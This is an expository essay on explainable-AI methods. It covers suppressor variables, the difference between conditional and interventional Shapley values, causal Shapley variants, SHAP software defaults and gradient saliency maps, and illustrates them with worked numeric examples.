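Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a small example completely. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input is x1 = z + noise, and the other, x2, is nothing but noise. The noise terms have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. In the best linear classifier, the weights of x1 and x2 have the ratio

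1 : −c·s1/s2

The suppressor x2 thus gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise terms correlate, but its covariance with the output (the correlation before rescaling) is proportional to c·s1·s2 − (c·s1/s2)·s2², which is zero. Wilming and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. That depends on the units of measurement. With standardized inputs, the suppressor's weight in this example is always the smaller one.

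They then calculated whether popular explanation methods would assign importance to the suppressor. Partial dependence plots do, and so do permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy drops, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision. The few methods that assign it no importance include a plot of the average output among cases where the input has a given value, and the remedy from 2014, which replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the output. Brain researchers still use this remedy, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

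The partial dependence plot and the plot of observed averages disagree because the first is made by setting the input and the second by observing it. The critics prefer the observed averages because they define an important input as one that is statistically dependent on the target, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) does. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that people assume this kind of importance when they use explanations to make discoveries, check a model against expert knowledge or choose a treatment. A method that credits suppressors would mislead them. In the breakfast example, they might conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes.

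Crediting carbohydrate is still correct, because the network relies on it. Suppose the clinic's software enters 0 when nobody has asked about breakfast. A patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrate and has a glucose value of 130 would then get an output above 0.99 instead of 0.21. An engineer who knew only that carbohydrate doesn't correlate with the output might think the field could safely be left blank.

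Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further in an example where the input x1 equals the target minus x2, and the model adds x1 and x2 to recover the target. They write that intervening on x2 would not affect the model's output. This is true if someone changes x2 in the world, because x1 then changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, but not if someone overwrites only the value of x2 that the model receives, which changes the output by the full amount of the edit. Janzing and colleagues introduced the distinction between true features and fed-in values for such cases. If the patient with a glucose value of 130 had eaten 30 grams instead of 60, the measurement would have been 118 and the output would still have been 0.21. Typing 30 into the form without changing the glucose value gives an output of 0.97.

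*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between being true to the model and being true to the data depends on the application. Its examples are credit scoring, where people want to know how the model decides, and biology, where they want to learn about the organism.

Sometimes people need to know about both reliance and correlation. A regulator may find that a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex or race. As Haufe, Wilming and colleagues say, the model could be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another input. Suppose an aptitude test underrates members of one group by 5 points, and the groups are equally able. A network that adds 5 points to these applicants' scores relies on group membership, but its output doesn't correlate with group membership. If the network favored one group beyond this correction,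 its output would also correlate with membership. The regulator needs to know about both reliance and correlation to distinguish these two possibilities, and in this simple case that is enough. In practice, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, so the cases will be harder to separate.

An image network may respond to a watermark because it is more common in one class of pictures, a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. But if the watermark is equally common in all classes, the network may respond to it only to remove its effect on other pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate. The network need not do worse on pictures without watermarks, because they contain nothing to remove. A blank carbohydrate field is different, because the breakfast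 has still raised the patient's glucose.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for keeping suppressors out of explanations of individual outputs. It approximates the network near one input by a linear model, then converts that model's weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the output. On a benchmark of synthetic images, it credited fewer uninformative pixels than other methods. This is an improvement for someone studying the target, but a method that gives carbohydrate no credit cannot also measure what the network relies on.

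### Two networks with identical records

The problems so far come from comparing the output with one input at a time. Analyzing all the inputs together helps, but in some cases no analysis of the records is enough. Suppose x1 = x2 in every recorded case, and one network computes f = x1 while another computes g = x2. Their records are identical, and so is anything calculated from them. But overwriting x1 with a different value changes the output of f and not that of g. No one can tell the networks apart by their outputs until x1 and x2 differ.

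If the inputs x1 and x2 and the output are single bits, the records show that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. The records don't include the other two input combinations, so four rules fit: the output is x1, it is x2, it is 1 only if both inputs are 1, or it is 1 if at least one of them is. Each further missing combination doubles the number of rules that fit, so 20 missing combinations leave more than a million.

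Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower limit on the errors made when predicting the results of interventions from records alone. If two rules fit all the records but disagree about the results of some interventions, any prediction about those interventions must be wrong under at least one of the rules. Someone who predicts from the records alone will therefore be wrong, under one of the two rules, in at least half of the cases where they disagree. More records of the same kind do not lower this limit. The networks f and g disagree every time someone overwrites a single bit, so in the worst case, predictions of the results from the records are right at most half the time.

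The same ambiguity affects what a network learns during training. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on pictures of three handwritten digits. If one digit, the pointer, is below 5, the left digit counts; otherwise the right one does. The network's task is to determine whether the digit that counts is 5 or more. In the training pictures, digits from 5 up were reddish and smaller digits greenish, so rules based on shape and color gave the same answers. After training on up to 60,000 pictures, the networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in a picture, for example by changing its color, the networks' answers differed from those of the shape rule 26% of the time. The color rule's answers differ from the shape rule's equally often, and the researchers concluded that the networks had learned to read color.

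Perfect accuracy on new pictures did not reveal this, but interventions did. In a related experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues started with a set of candidate explanations for each network and chose edits for which the remaining candidates predicted different responses. About 14 edits per picture, on average, were enough to predict the network's response to every other edit up to a certain size, as long as the correct explanation was among the candidates.

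### When records are enough

If the records include all the network's inputs in enough combinations, they do show what it relies on. In the additive network, the slope of the output on x1 is s1 = a + b·r, and the slope on x2 is s2 = b + a·r. These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

a = (s1 − r·s2) / (1 − r²)

For the weights 1 and −4 with r = 0.5, the slopes are −1 and −3.5, and the formula gives the correct weight, a = (−1 + 1.75)/0.75 = 1. Multiple regression, which fits the output to both inputs at once, does this calculation automatically. It fails when r is 1 or −1, because the formula then divides by zero, and near those values it is very sensitive to small errors. With r = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in s1 changes the calculated a by about 0.5.

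The principle extends beyond additive networks, because every record gives the value of f at one point. If every combination of inputs occurs, which is the overlap condition from back-door adjustment, the records form a complete table of f. The four rows of the exclusive-or table satisfy this condition, and so do the breakfast records in practice, since patients with the same glucose value have eaten different breakfasts. The records must also include every input. If they leave out x2, they again give the slope a + b·r.

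A modest overlap can make a large difference. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random color, large digits sometimes appeared in green and small ones in red. After the networks trained on enough such pictures, their disagreement with the shape rule fell from 26% to 3%.

Images and text are far from having full overlap. The pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible pictures, and the collection has only 70,000. Neighboring pixels also usually belong to the same stroke or the same patch of background, so the rest of the picture nearly determines any one pixel. To estimate that pixel's effect from records, one would need pictures that differ only at that pixel. Some pixels near the corners are black in every picture, so the records contain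 no information about what would happen if they were white.

In text, grammar and meaning limit which words occur together. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 sequences of ten words, and people have written almost none of them. Analyzing a network's recorded inputs and outputs therefore requires an assumption about how it behaves on other inputs, for example that it is roughly linear.

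Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, tried to measure the effects of a network's inputs from recorded inputs and outputs alone. They treat each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment. Their methods give the records different weights, chosen so that in the weighted data the "treatment" no longer correlates with the other inputs, and then fit the output to it. The approach requires four assumptions:

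- The recorded output is the one that the recorded inputs produce.
- The inputs in one case do not affect the output in another.
- No unrecorded variable affects both the "treatment" and the output.
- The data have overlap.

Any of these conditions can fail in studies of patients. A feed-forward network meets the first three as long as the records include all its inputs, but overlap can still fail. If x1 and x2 are always equal, no weighting of the records can separate their effects. The methods also require a correct statistical model of either the "treatment" or the output.

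Khademi and Honavar's experiments show how much such estimates depend on overlap. They say one test used the data and network from Chattopadhyay and colleagues' sequence-sorting experiment, in which replacing the third number with noise never changed the result. They applied six estimation methods to 1,000 records, and with all six, the third input appeared to have a clear effect, roughly as large as that of the first. If the network was the same, all six methods were wrong about the third input. The records contain almost no cases with the first number near +1 and the third near −1, so the methods had little basis for separating the effects of the two inputs.

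To study a network that classifies MNIST digits, Khademi and Honavar first compressed each image's 784 pixels to ten numbers, partly to make the results easier to display. The classifier never receives these ten numbers. Details lost in the compression could both affect its output and correlate with the ten numbers, which would violate the assumption about unrecorded variables. To check the results, they set some of the ten numbers to zero and looked at how the reconstructed picture changed. This tests which features of the picture the numbers represent, but not how the classifier responds to those features.

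They also studied a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. All six methods estimated the effect of age at between 15.2 and 16.8. For Jitter:RAP, a measure of irregular pitch, the estimates ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, with statistically significant results both above and below zero. The data also include Jitter:DDP, which is by definition three times Jitter:RAP, so the two are identical after standardization, as in the x1 = x2 case. Five of the six methods gave the pair large effects that nearly cancel, such as −4,776 and +4,851.

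Khademi and Honavar advise trusting the estimates on which the methods agree. Following this advice would have caught the problem with Jitter:RAP, but not the one with the third input in the earlier test, where all six methods agreed. They also say that their approach works for any model whose inputs one can choose and whose outputs one can observe. Someone with that access can change an input directly and run the model again.

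## Shapley values and the choice of how to fill in missing inputs

Anyone who can run a network can change its inputs directly, but an input's effect often depends on the values of the others, and listing every combination soon becomes impractical. People who want one score per input often use Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs. Calculating them requires the output the network would give if only some of its inputs were available. A network cannot run with missing inputs, so whoever calculates the scores has to fill in the missing values. One method uses values that usually occur with the known ones, which corresponds to p(y|x). Another chooses values without regard to the known ones, which corresponds to p(y|do(x)). The same input can get a score of zero under one method and a nonzero score under the other.

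### Dividing the earnings of a group

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. A coalition is any subset of the players, and a value function v gives the amount each coalition would earn by itself. Suppose Ann earns $80 a night playing the piano alone, Ben earns $60 singing alone, and together they earn $200. If Ann arrives first, she brings in $80 and Ben adds $120. If Ben arrives first, he brings in $60 and Ann adds $140. Shapley's rule gives each player the average of their contributions over the two orders, so Ann gets $110 and Ben gets $90.

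With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, for example, i arrives first in a third of the orders, second, after a given player, in a sixth, and last in a third. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S.

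Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to what the whole group earns.
- Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the group plays two games, each player's payment for the pair of games is the sum of the payments for each.

### Two ways to leave an input out

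For a network, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output in one case and the average output. The value of a coalition is the output we would expect from knowing only the inputs in it. There are two common definitions:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

To calculate the conditional version, we average the outputs of the records in which the inputs in S have the given values. To calculate the interventional version, E[Y|do(x_S)], we overwrite the inputs in S with the given values in every record, run the network and average the outputs. The other inputs keep their correlations with one another because they still come from the same record.

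The boiler network computes 1 + 6 × gauge + 2 × thermometer, and the two instruments agree nine times out of ten. When both read high, the output is 9. The average output is 5, so there are 4 units of credit to divide between the gauge and the thermometer.

| Readings we know | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Gauge | 8.8 | 8 |
| Thermometer | 8.4 | 6 |
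| Both | 9 | 9 |

With the conditional values, the gauge adds 3.8 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 2.2. The thermometer adds 3.4 if first and 0.2 if second, so its credit is 1.8. With the interventional values, the gauge adds 3 in either position and the thermometer adds 1, so their credits are 3 and 1. If the instruments were independent, the two methods would agree.

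In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee combined earlier work on such scores in SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which became the standard software for calculating them. They defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but that is hard to compute, so their program approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that inputs are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the program by estimating the conditional values more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional function was the right one to use, and that these changes made the program worse.

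### Credit for an input that the network ignores

The main example is a network that computes f = x1 and ignores x2. Each input is a bit that is 1 half the time, and the two are always equal in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide the remaining 1/2 between the two inputs.

Under the conditional definition, learning that x2 is 1 tells us that x1 is also 1, so it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. If x1 is already known, x2 adds nothing. The credit for x2 is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, and x1 also gets 1/4. Under the interventional definition, overwriting x2 leaves the expected output at 1/2. x2 adds nothing whether or not x1 is already known, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1/2.

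This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because that condition is about the value function v. Observing x2 helps to predict the output, so x2 adds something to v even though it adds nothing to f. Sundararajan and Najmi, who had already noticed that conditional values can credit unused inputs, proposed a stricter condition, under which an input that never changes f must get zero. Interventional values always meet this condition.

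Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a network that computes a·x1 + b·x2 from standardized inputs with correlation r. The conditional credit of x1 is

a·x1 + (r/2)(b·x1 − a·x2)

and its interventional credit is just a·x1. The formula assumes that the average of each input is a linear function of the other. If a = 0, the network ignores x1, but x1 still gets r·b·x1/2. The credit can also have the wrong sign. Take the weights 1 and −4 with r = 0.5, in a case where both inputs are 1. The interventional credit of x1 is 1, and its conditional credit is −0.25, although raising x1 raises the output.

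Janzing and colleagues also ran tests on linear models, defining the correct credit for an input as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The first two tests used correlated inputs drawn from normal distributions. One had three inputs, one of them with zero weight, and the other had ten, three of them with zero weight. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times with new random weights and cases. The third test used real measurements from people carrying smartphones, with 561 features in 10,299 records. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. In all three tests, interventional values came closer to the credit defined as correct, and in the first two they were most precise for the inputs with zero weight.

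These tests used an input's weight times its distance from its average as the correct answer. For a linear model, that product is the interventional Shapley value, so the interventional method could only be wrong through estimation error. The results show that correlated inputs can make conditional values differ a lot from interventional ones, but they give no reason to prefer either method beyond the reason for choosing that standard.

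### What an interventional value proves

If a network ignores an input, overwriting that input never changes the output, so its interventional value is zero in every case. A nonzero value therefore proves that the network relies on the input, unless the value is an artifact of sampling. Interventional values also detect reliance that we miss if we set one input at a time and average the output over the others. For the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, setting either bit alone leaves the average output at 1/2, and setting the second bit then changes it to 0 or 1. Each bit is set second in half of the orderings, so its value is 1/4 or −1/4.

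A Shapley value of zero in one case doesn't prove that the network ignores the input. In a linear network, an input that equals its average gets zero whatever its weight. Sundararajan and Najmi raise a related objection, using a network that adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose the first is nearly always 2 and the second is 2 only half the time. When both are 2, the second gets more credit, although the network treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because the credit is meant to explain why the output differs from its average, and the more unusual value contributes more to that difference.

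The size of a Shapley value is also a poor guide to what a change in the input would do. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and have averages of zero. The expected output is zero unless all the inputs are known, so the Shapley values split the output equally. For three inputs of 10, 1 and 1, each gets 3.33, but raising the first by one unit changes the output from 10 to 11, while raising the second by one unit changes it to 20. In another of the paper's examples, a score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2, the average score is 0, and x gets a credit of +2. Raising x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum, but they might conclude from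 the credit that a higher x would help.

### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of Shapley value in settings where people might want different things from an explanation. In the first, they used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated Shapley values for these four inputs and for body mass index, which the model never received. The interventional value of body mass index was necessarily zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with inputs that the model did receive. Including it in the conditional calculation reduced the share of credit that went to the other four.

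The next experiment used records from LendingClub, a lending website. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, and asked which explanation would better help rejected applicants lower their predicted risk. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, replaced the top ten with each input's average value, one after another, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. (Log odds are probabilities rescaled so that a logistic regression's output is linear in its inputs.) The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

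The result of this experiment also follows from its design. In a linear model, replacing an input with its average lowers the output by exactly the input's interventional Shapley value, so no ranking can do better than the interventional one. The experiment is still useful in practice, because an applicant who followed the conditional ranking could waste effort on inputs that the model ignores. However, it only tests changes to the values fed into the model, while an applicant has to change the true features.

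Conditional values did better in the gene experiment, which used real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the ranking, conditional values had found more of the 40 causal genes than interventional values had. Both did better than a random ranking.

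The reason is that a lasso tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group, and it may pick the wrong one. Conditional values give some of that gene's credit to the genes correlated with it, including the one that drives the response. Body mass index got its credit in the same way. The method does not distinguish the gene that drives the response from the others, so it also credits genes that have no effect, but in this experiment the gain was larger than the loss.

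Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which tends to spread its weights over correlated inputs, and calculated interventional values for it. These recovered more of the causal genes than the lasso's interventional values did, and about as many as the conditional method. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even for someone who wants to learn about biology, choosing a better model may help more than choosing a different value function.

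Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for most explanations, where people want to know about the model, and conditional values for discovering relationships in the data.

### Copying an input changes the credit

If inputs that a network ignores can get credit, someone has to decide which variables to include among the players. Kumar and colleagues show with a short calculation that this decision changes the credit of all the others. To apply their calculation to the boiler network, suppose a second display in the boiler room always copies the gauge, and the network does not receive its reading. Someone adds the copy to the list of players and recalculates the conditional values for the case where both instruments read high.

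The copy gives the same information as the gauge. The thermometer comes first in a third of the orders and adds 3.4. In the rest, the gauge or its copy is already there, and the thermometer adds only 0.2. Its credit is therefore 3.4/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 1.27. The gauge adds 3.8 in the third of the orders where it comes first, 0.6 in the sixth where it follows only the thermometer, and nothing when the copy is already there. Its credit is therefore 3.8/3 + 0.6/6 = 1.37, and the copy gets the same.

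| | Thermometer | Gauge | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 1.8 | 2.2 | |
| With a copy of the gauge | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The thermometer's credit has fallen by nearly a third, although the network, the boiler and the readings are the same as before. The gauge and its copy have a combined credit of 2.73, more than the gauge had alone. Copying the thermometer instead would have put the combined credit of the thermometer and its copy above the gauge's, 2.33 to 1.67. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give different results if one listed both a sensitive trait and a perfect stand-in for it, and the other listed only one of them.

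Interventional values don't change when someone adds a variable that the network ignores, but they can differ between networks that give identical outputs on every real case. If a network receives both the gauge and the copy, training may put all the weight on one, all on the other, or some on each, and the interventional values depend on that split. Kumar and colleagues count this as a defect, because the difference comes from the networks' behavior on inputs that never occur. For someone who wants to know what a network relies on, the values should differ, since the networks would respond differently if one display broke. It is a defect for someone who cares only about cases in which the two displays agree.

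### The case for conditional values

There are two main arguments for conditional values besides their use in learning about data. One is that interventional values can depend on off-distribution inputs. They mix the known inputs of one case with the remaining inputs of others, which can produce combinations such as Rozenfeld's example of a driver under 16 with a license. A network's outputs for such inputs may be arbitrary. Aas, Jullum and Løland made this objection with risk management in mind. They developed ways to fill in the missing inputs with plausible values, such as assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution or giving more weight to records that resemble the known inputs. Frye and colleagues used a neural network that learns what realistic inputs look like.

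This replaces one estimation problem with another, because each coalition has its own conditional distribution, and twenty inputs have more than a million coalitions. The result depends on how well someone has modeled the data as well as on the network.

The other argument concerns proxies. A lender's network may receive postcodes but not race, and still treat people of different races differently, because where people live correlates with race. Race then has an interventional value of zero. That is correct, since race is not an input to the network, but a regulator who saw only the zero could miss the problem. Adler and colleagues hold that one should measure how well the other inputs predict a trait, and Kumar and colleagues observe that conditional values follow the same principle. If race is included as a player, it gets credit for what it reveals about the postcode. Chen and colleagues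 make the same point about body mass index, but add that there are other ways to find proxies, including ordinary correlation analysis.

Those simpler methods may be preferable, because a conditional Shapley value is not a clean measure of association either. With two inputs, half of an input's credit comes from what it reveals by itself, and half from what it adds once the other input is known. The breakfast example, where carbohydrate correlates with neither diabetes nor the output, shows the effect of the second half. The patient with a glucose value of 130 who ate 30 grams of carbohydrate gets an output of 0.97, against an average of 0.15. The conditional credit is about 0.42 for glucose and 0.40 for carbohydrate. An input can therefore get conditional credit even if the model does not rely on it, like x2 in Janzing and colleagues' example, or if it does not correlate with the output,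 like carbohydrate.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defends conditional values more modestly than some earlier work does. He grants that interventional values are a legitimate way to study the prediction function, and argues that conditional values measure something else, namely which inputs carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. That seems right, as long as people who report conditional values don't then claim that the network uses the inputs with high scores.

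### Shapley values with a causal graph of the world

The interventional value function treats an intervention as a change to the values fed into the network. In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values for people who want to know what would happen if someone changed the true features. Causal Shapley values also use E[f(X)|do(x_S)] as the value function, but apply the do-operator to a causal graph of the features, so setting one feature also changes the features it affects.

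The network f = x1 shows how much depends on that graph. In the data, x1 and x2 are again always equal, and both are 1 for the input being explained.

| How the true features are linked | Causal credit of x1 | Causal credit of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 ← common cause → x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 → x1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, x2 gets credit because setting the true x2 changes the true x1, which the network receives. Someone who can act on x2 would want to know this. But the three rows describe the same network and the same data, so the differences between them are not information about the network.

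Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, go further by counting only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. In the last row, x2 would always be added first and get the full 1/2, while x1 would get 0 even though it is the only input the network uses.

Rozenfeld uses values of this kind to argue against the conditional method. If x1 affects x2, only the order with x1 first counts, and x1 gets a credit of 1/2 and x2 gets 0; if x2 affects x1, only the opposite order counts, and the credits are swapped. Averaging the two cases gives each input 1/4, which is its conditional value. He concludes that the conditional method treats every correlation as causation in both directions at once, and is therefore fundamentally flawed. The arithmetic is correct, but with two inputs a Shapley value is by definition the average over the two orders, and each causal direction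 allows one of them. The result shows what goes wrong when people read conditional values as causal effects, but it isn't an objection to Gnasso, who doesn't read them that way.

Researchers who accept the need for a causal graph still disagree about how to share credit along its arrows. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a linear model in which feature X2 is calculated from feature X1. Once the method accounts for this dependency, half of X2's credit moves to X1. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both causal versions of Shapley values. The symmetric version sets an effect to its observed value while leaving its cause unset, which the researchers consider incoherent. They object to the asymmetric version because it always adds a cause before its effects, so the cause never gets credit for what it achieves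 in combination with them. Their own method treats the arrows of the graph, instead of the features, as the players.

Martin and Haufe proposed cc-Shapley values (for "causal context") to keep suppressors such as carbohydrate from getting credit. They replace what input x_j adds to a coalition S with

E[target | x_j, do(x_S)] − E[target | do(x_S)]

To compute a cc-Shapley value, one observes the input of interest and sets the others. Carbohydrate is informative about diabetes when one observes glucose, because glucose is a collider. But a glucose value that someone has set carries no information about its causes, so carbohydrate becomes uninformative and its cc-Shapley value is zero. Setting the input of interest too would not work, because neither glucose nor breakfast affects whether the patient has diabetes, so every input would get zero.

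The drawback is that the credits no longer add up to the full amount to be explained. For the patient with an output of 0.97, that amount is 0.82, but glucose still gets 0.42 and carbohydrate gets nothing.

The second example is a simulation of diabetes, with blood glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index as inputs. Conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, because it offers an explanation other than diabetes for a given blood sugar level. The cc-Shapley values showed it raising the risk, in line with medical knowledge. Martin and Haufe also used measurements of eight proteins in cells, for which biologists have worked out a causal graph, and predicted the amount of one from the other seven. On its own, the protein PKC has a slight positive association with the target. Conventional values made its role look mixed or even negative, while cc-Shapley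 values kept it positive.

The method requires the causal graph, which people seldom know, and assumes no hidden confounders. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of an input and a coalition, which becomes impractical with many inputs. Martin and Haufe do not apply it to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. Like other methods that give suppressors no credit, it describes the target rather than what the network relies on.

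### What the software computes

KernelSHAP, SHAP's method for any type of model, uses the interventional value function by default. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and uses a weighted regression to estimate the Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, SHAP has chosen the method automatically since version 0.47, according to its documentation. If the user provides background data (the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random records), SHAP calculates interventional values. Otherwise it uses a "tree path dependent" method. The documentation cites Janzing and colleagues for the interventional approach.

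That method follows each tree down from the top, taking the matching branch wherever the tree splits on a known input. Where the input is missing, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. The result only roughly approximates a conditional value function, though it is often described as one. Suppose a tree computes f = x1 with a single split on x1. When only x2 is known, the method weights the two branches equally and gets 1/2, so x2 receives no credit, as with interventional values. The counts in the tree contain no information about how x2 relates to x1. As Kumar and colleagues note, the method therefore cannot credit a variable that is absent from the trees, such as body mass index in the mortality model.

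Two analysts can thus run the same function on the same tree model and get different kinds of Shapley values if only one of them passes in a background dataset. Other packages have their own defaults. For example, shapiq uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user asks for the interventional one.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the interventional definition dominates recent research and the most common software, and that Lundberg and his colleagues adopted it themselves for its causal interpretation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses Sundararajan and Najmi's advice that anyone who publishes Shapley values should state which kind they calculated, since "the Shapley value" of an input is incomplete without that information, but it doesn't recommend one definition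 for every purpose.

It is less clear that the choice affects the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value, including conditional and interventional ones, with 37 participants, among them professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether cases were risky, given either a model's risk score and a chart of Shapley values or no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions improved their performance compared with no explanation, but the explanations made them more confident in their decisions.

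## What a gradient saliency map computes

Calculating Shapley values takes many runs of a network, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. A gradient gives every pixel a score at once. It is the list of an output's derivatives, one for each input, and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradients of image classifiers into pictures they called saliency maps.

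A classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog" or "boat", and converts the scores into probabilities. To make a map for one photograph:

1. Run the network on it and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Calculate the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that also finds how to adjust the weights during training, does this in one backward pass through the network.
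3. Drop the signs. A pixel in a color photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, so keep the largest of its three results.
4. Draw a picture in which larger derivatives are brighter.

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but for images very close to a given one it behaves almost as if it were:

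score ≈ w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + constant

The weights in this approximation are the derivatives at that image, and the map shows their sizes.

Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, differentiates the score with respect to the activations in a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it averages these derivatives over each channel of the layer, adds up the channels weighted by their averages, and keeps only the positive part. This gives a coarse heat map, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph.

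### A very small intervention

Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a derivative is a limiting case of an individual effect. Take an actual input u, add a small amount ε to the value of x_i, leave everything else alone and run the network again:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(u with ε added to x_i) − f(u)] / ε

The gradient with respect to an input x_i approximately equals the change in the network's output when x_i is changed from u_i to u_i + ε, divided by ε. This change is an intervention on the value fed into the network, do(x_i = u_i + ε). The approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero.

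The calculation uses only the network and one image, so correlations between inputs cannot affect it. For the network a·x1 + b·x2, the derivatives are a and b whatever the correlation. With weights 1 and −2 and a correlation of 0.5, x1 is uncorrelated with the output in the data, but its derivative is 1, which is its true effect. If the network computes f = x1 and x2 is an unused input that always equals x1, the derivatives are 1 and 0, whereas a conditional Shapley value gives x2 half the credit.

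*Local Additive Feature Attribution* classifies all gradient methods as associational and says they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for claims about an object's true features, but by Janzing and colleagues' argument it is wrong for claims about the values fed into the network.

A nonzero derivative therefore proves that the network's score relies on that pixel.

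### Small changes and large ones

A function can depend on an input even where its derivative with respect to that input is zero. Suppose f = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build this function from a single ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They report that this flattening, called saturation, can cause the gradient to highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph.

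The diabetes predictor has the same problem in a milder form. For a patient with a glucose value of 130 who ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, the output is 0.97, near its ceiling of 1. The derivative with respect to carbohydrate is about −0.0046 per gram. At that rate, another 30 grams would lower the output by 0.14, but entering 60 grams lowers it by 0.76, to 0.21.

Whether the small or the large change matters depends on the question. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, distinguish sensitivity, which is how the output responds to a slight change in the input, from attribution, which divides the output, or its difference from a reference value, among the inputs. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could derive each kind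 of explanation for the system itself. Sensitivity and attribution methods measured different things, so neither is a poor approximation to the other.

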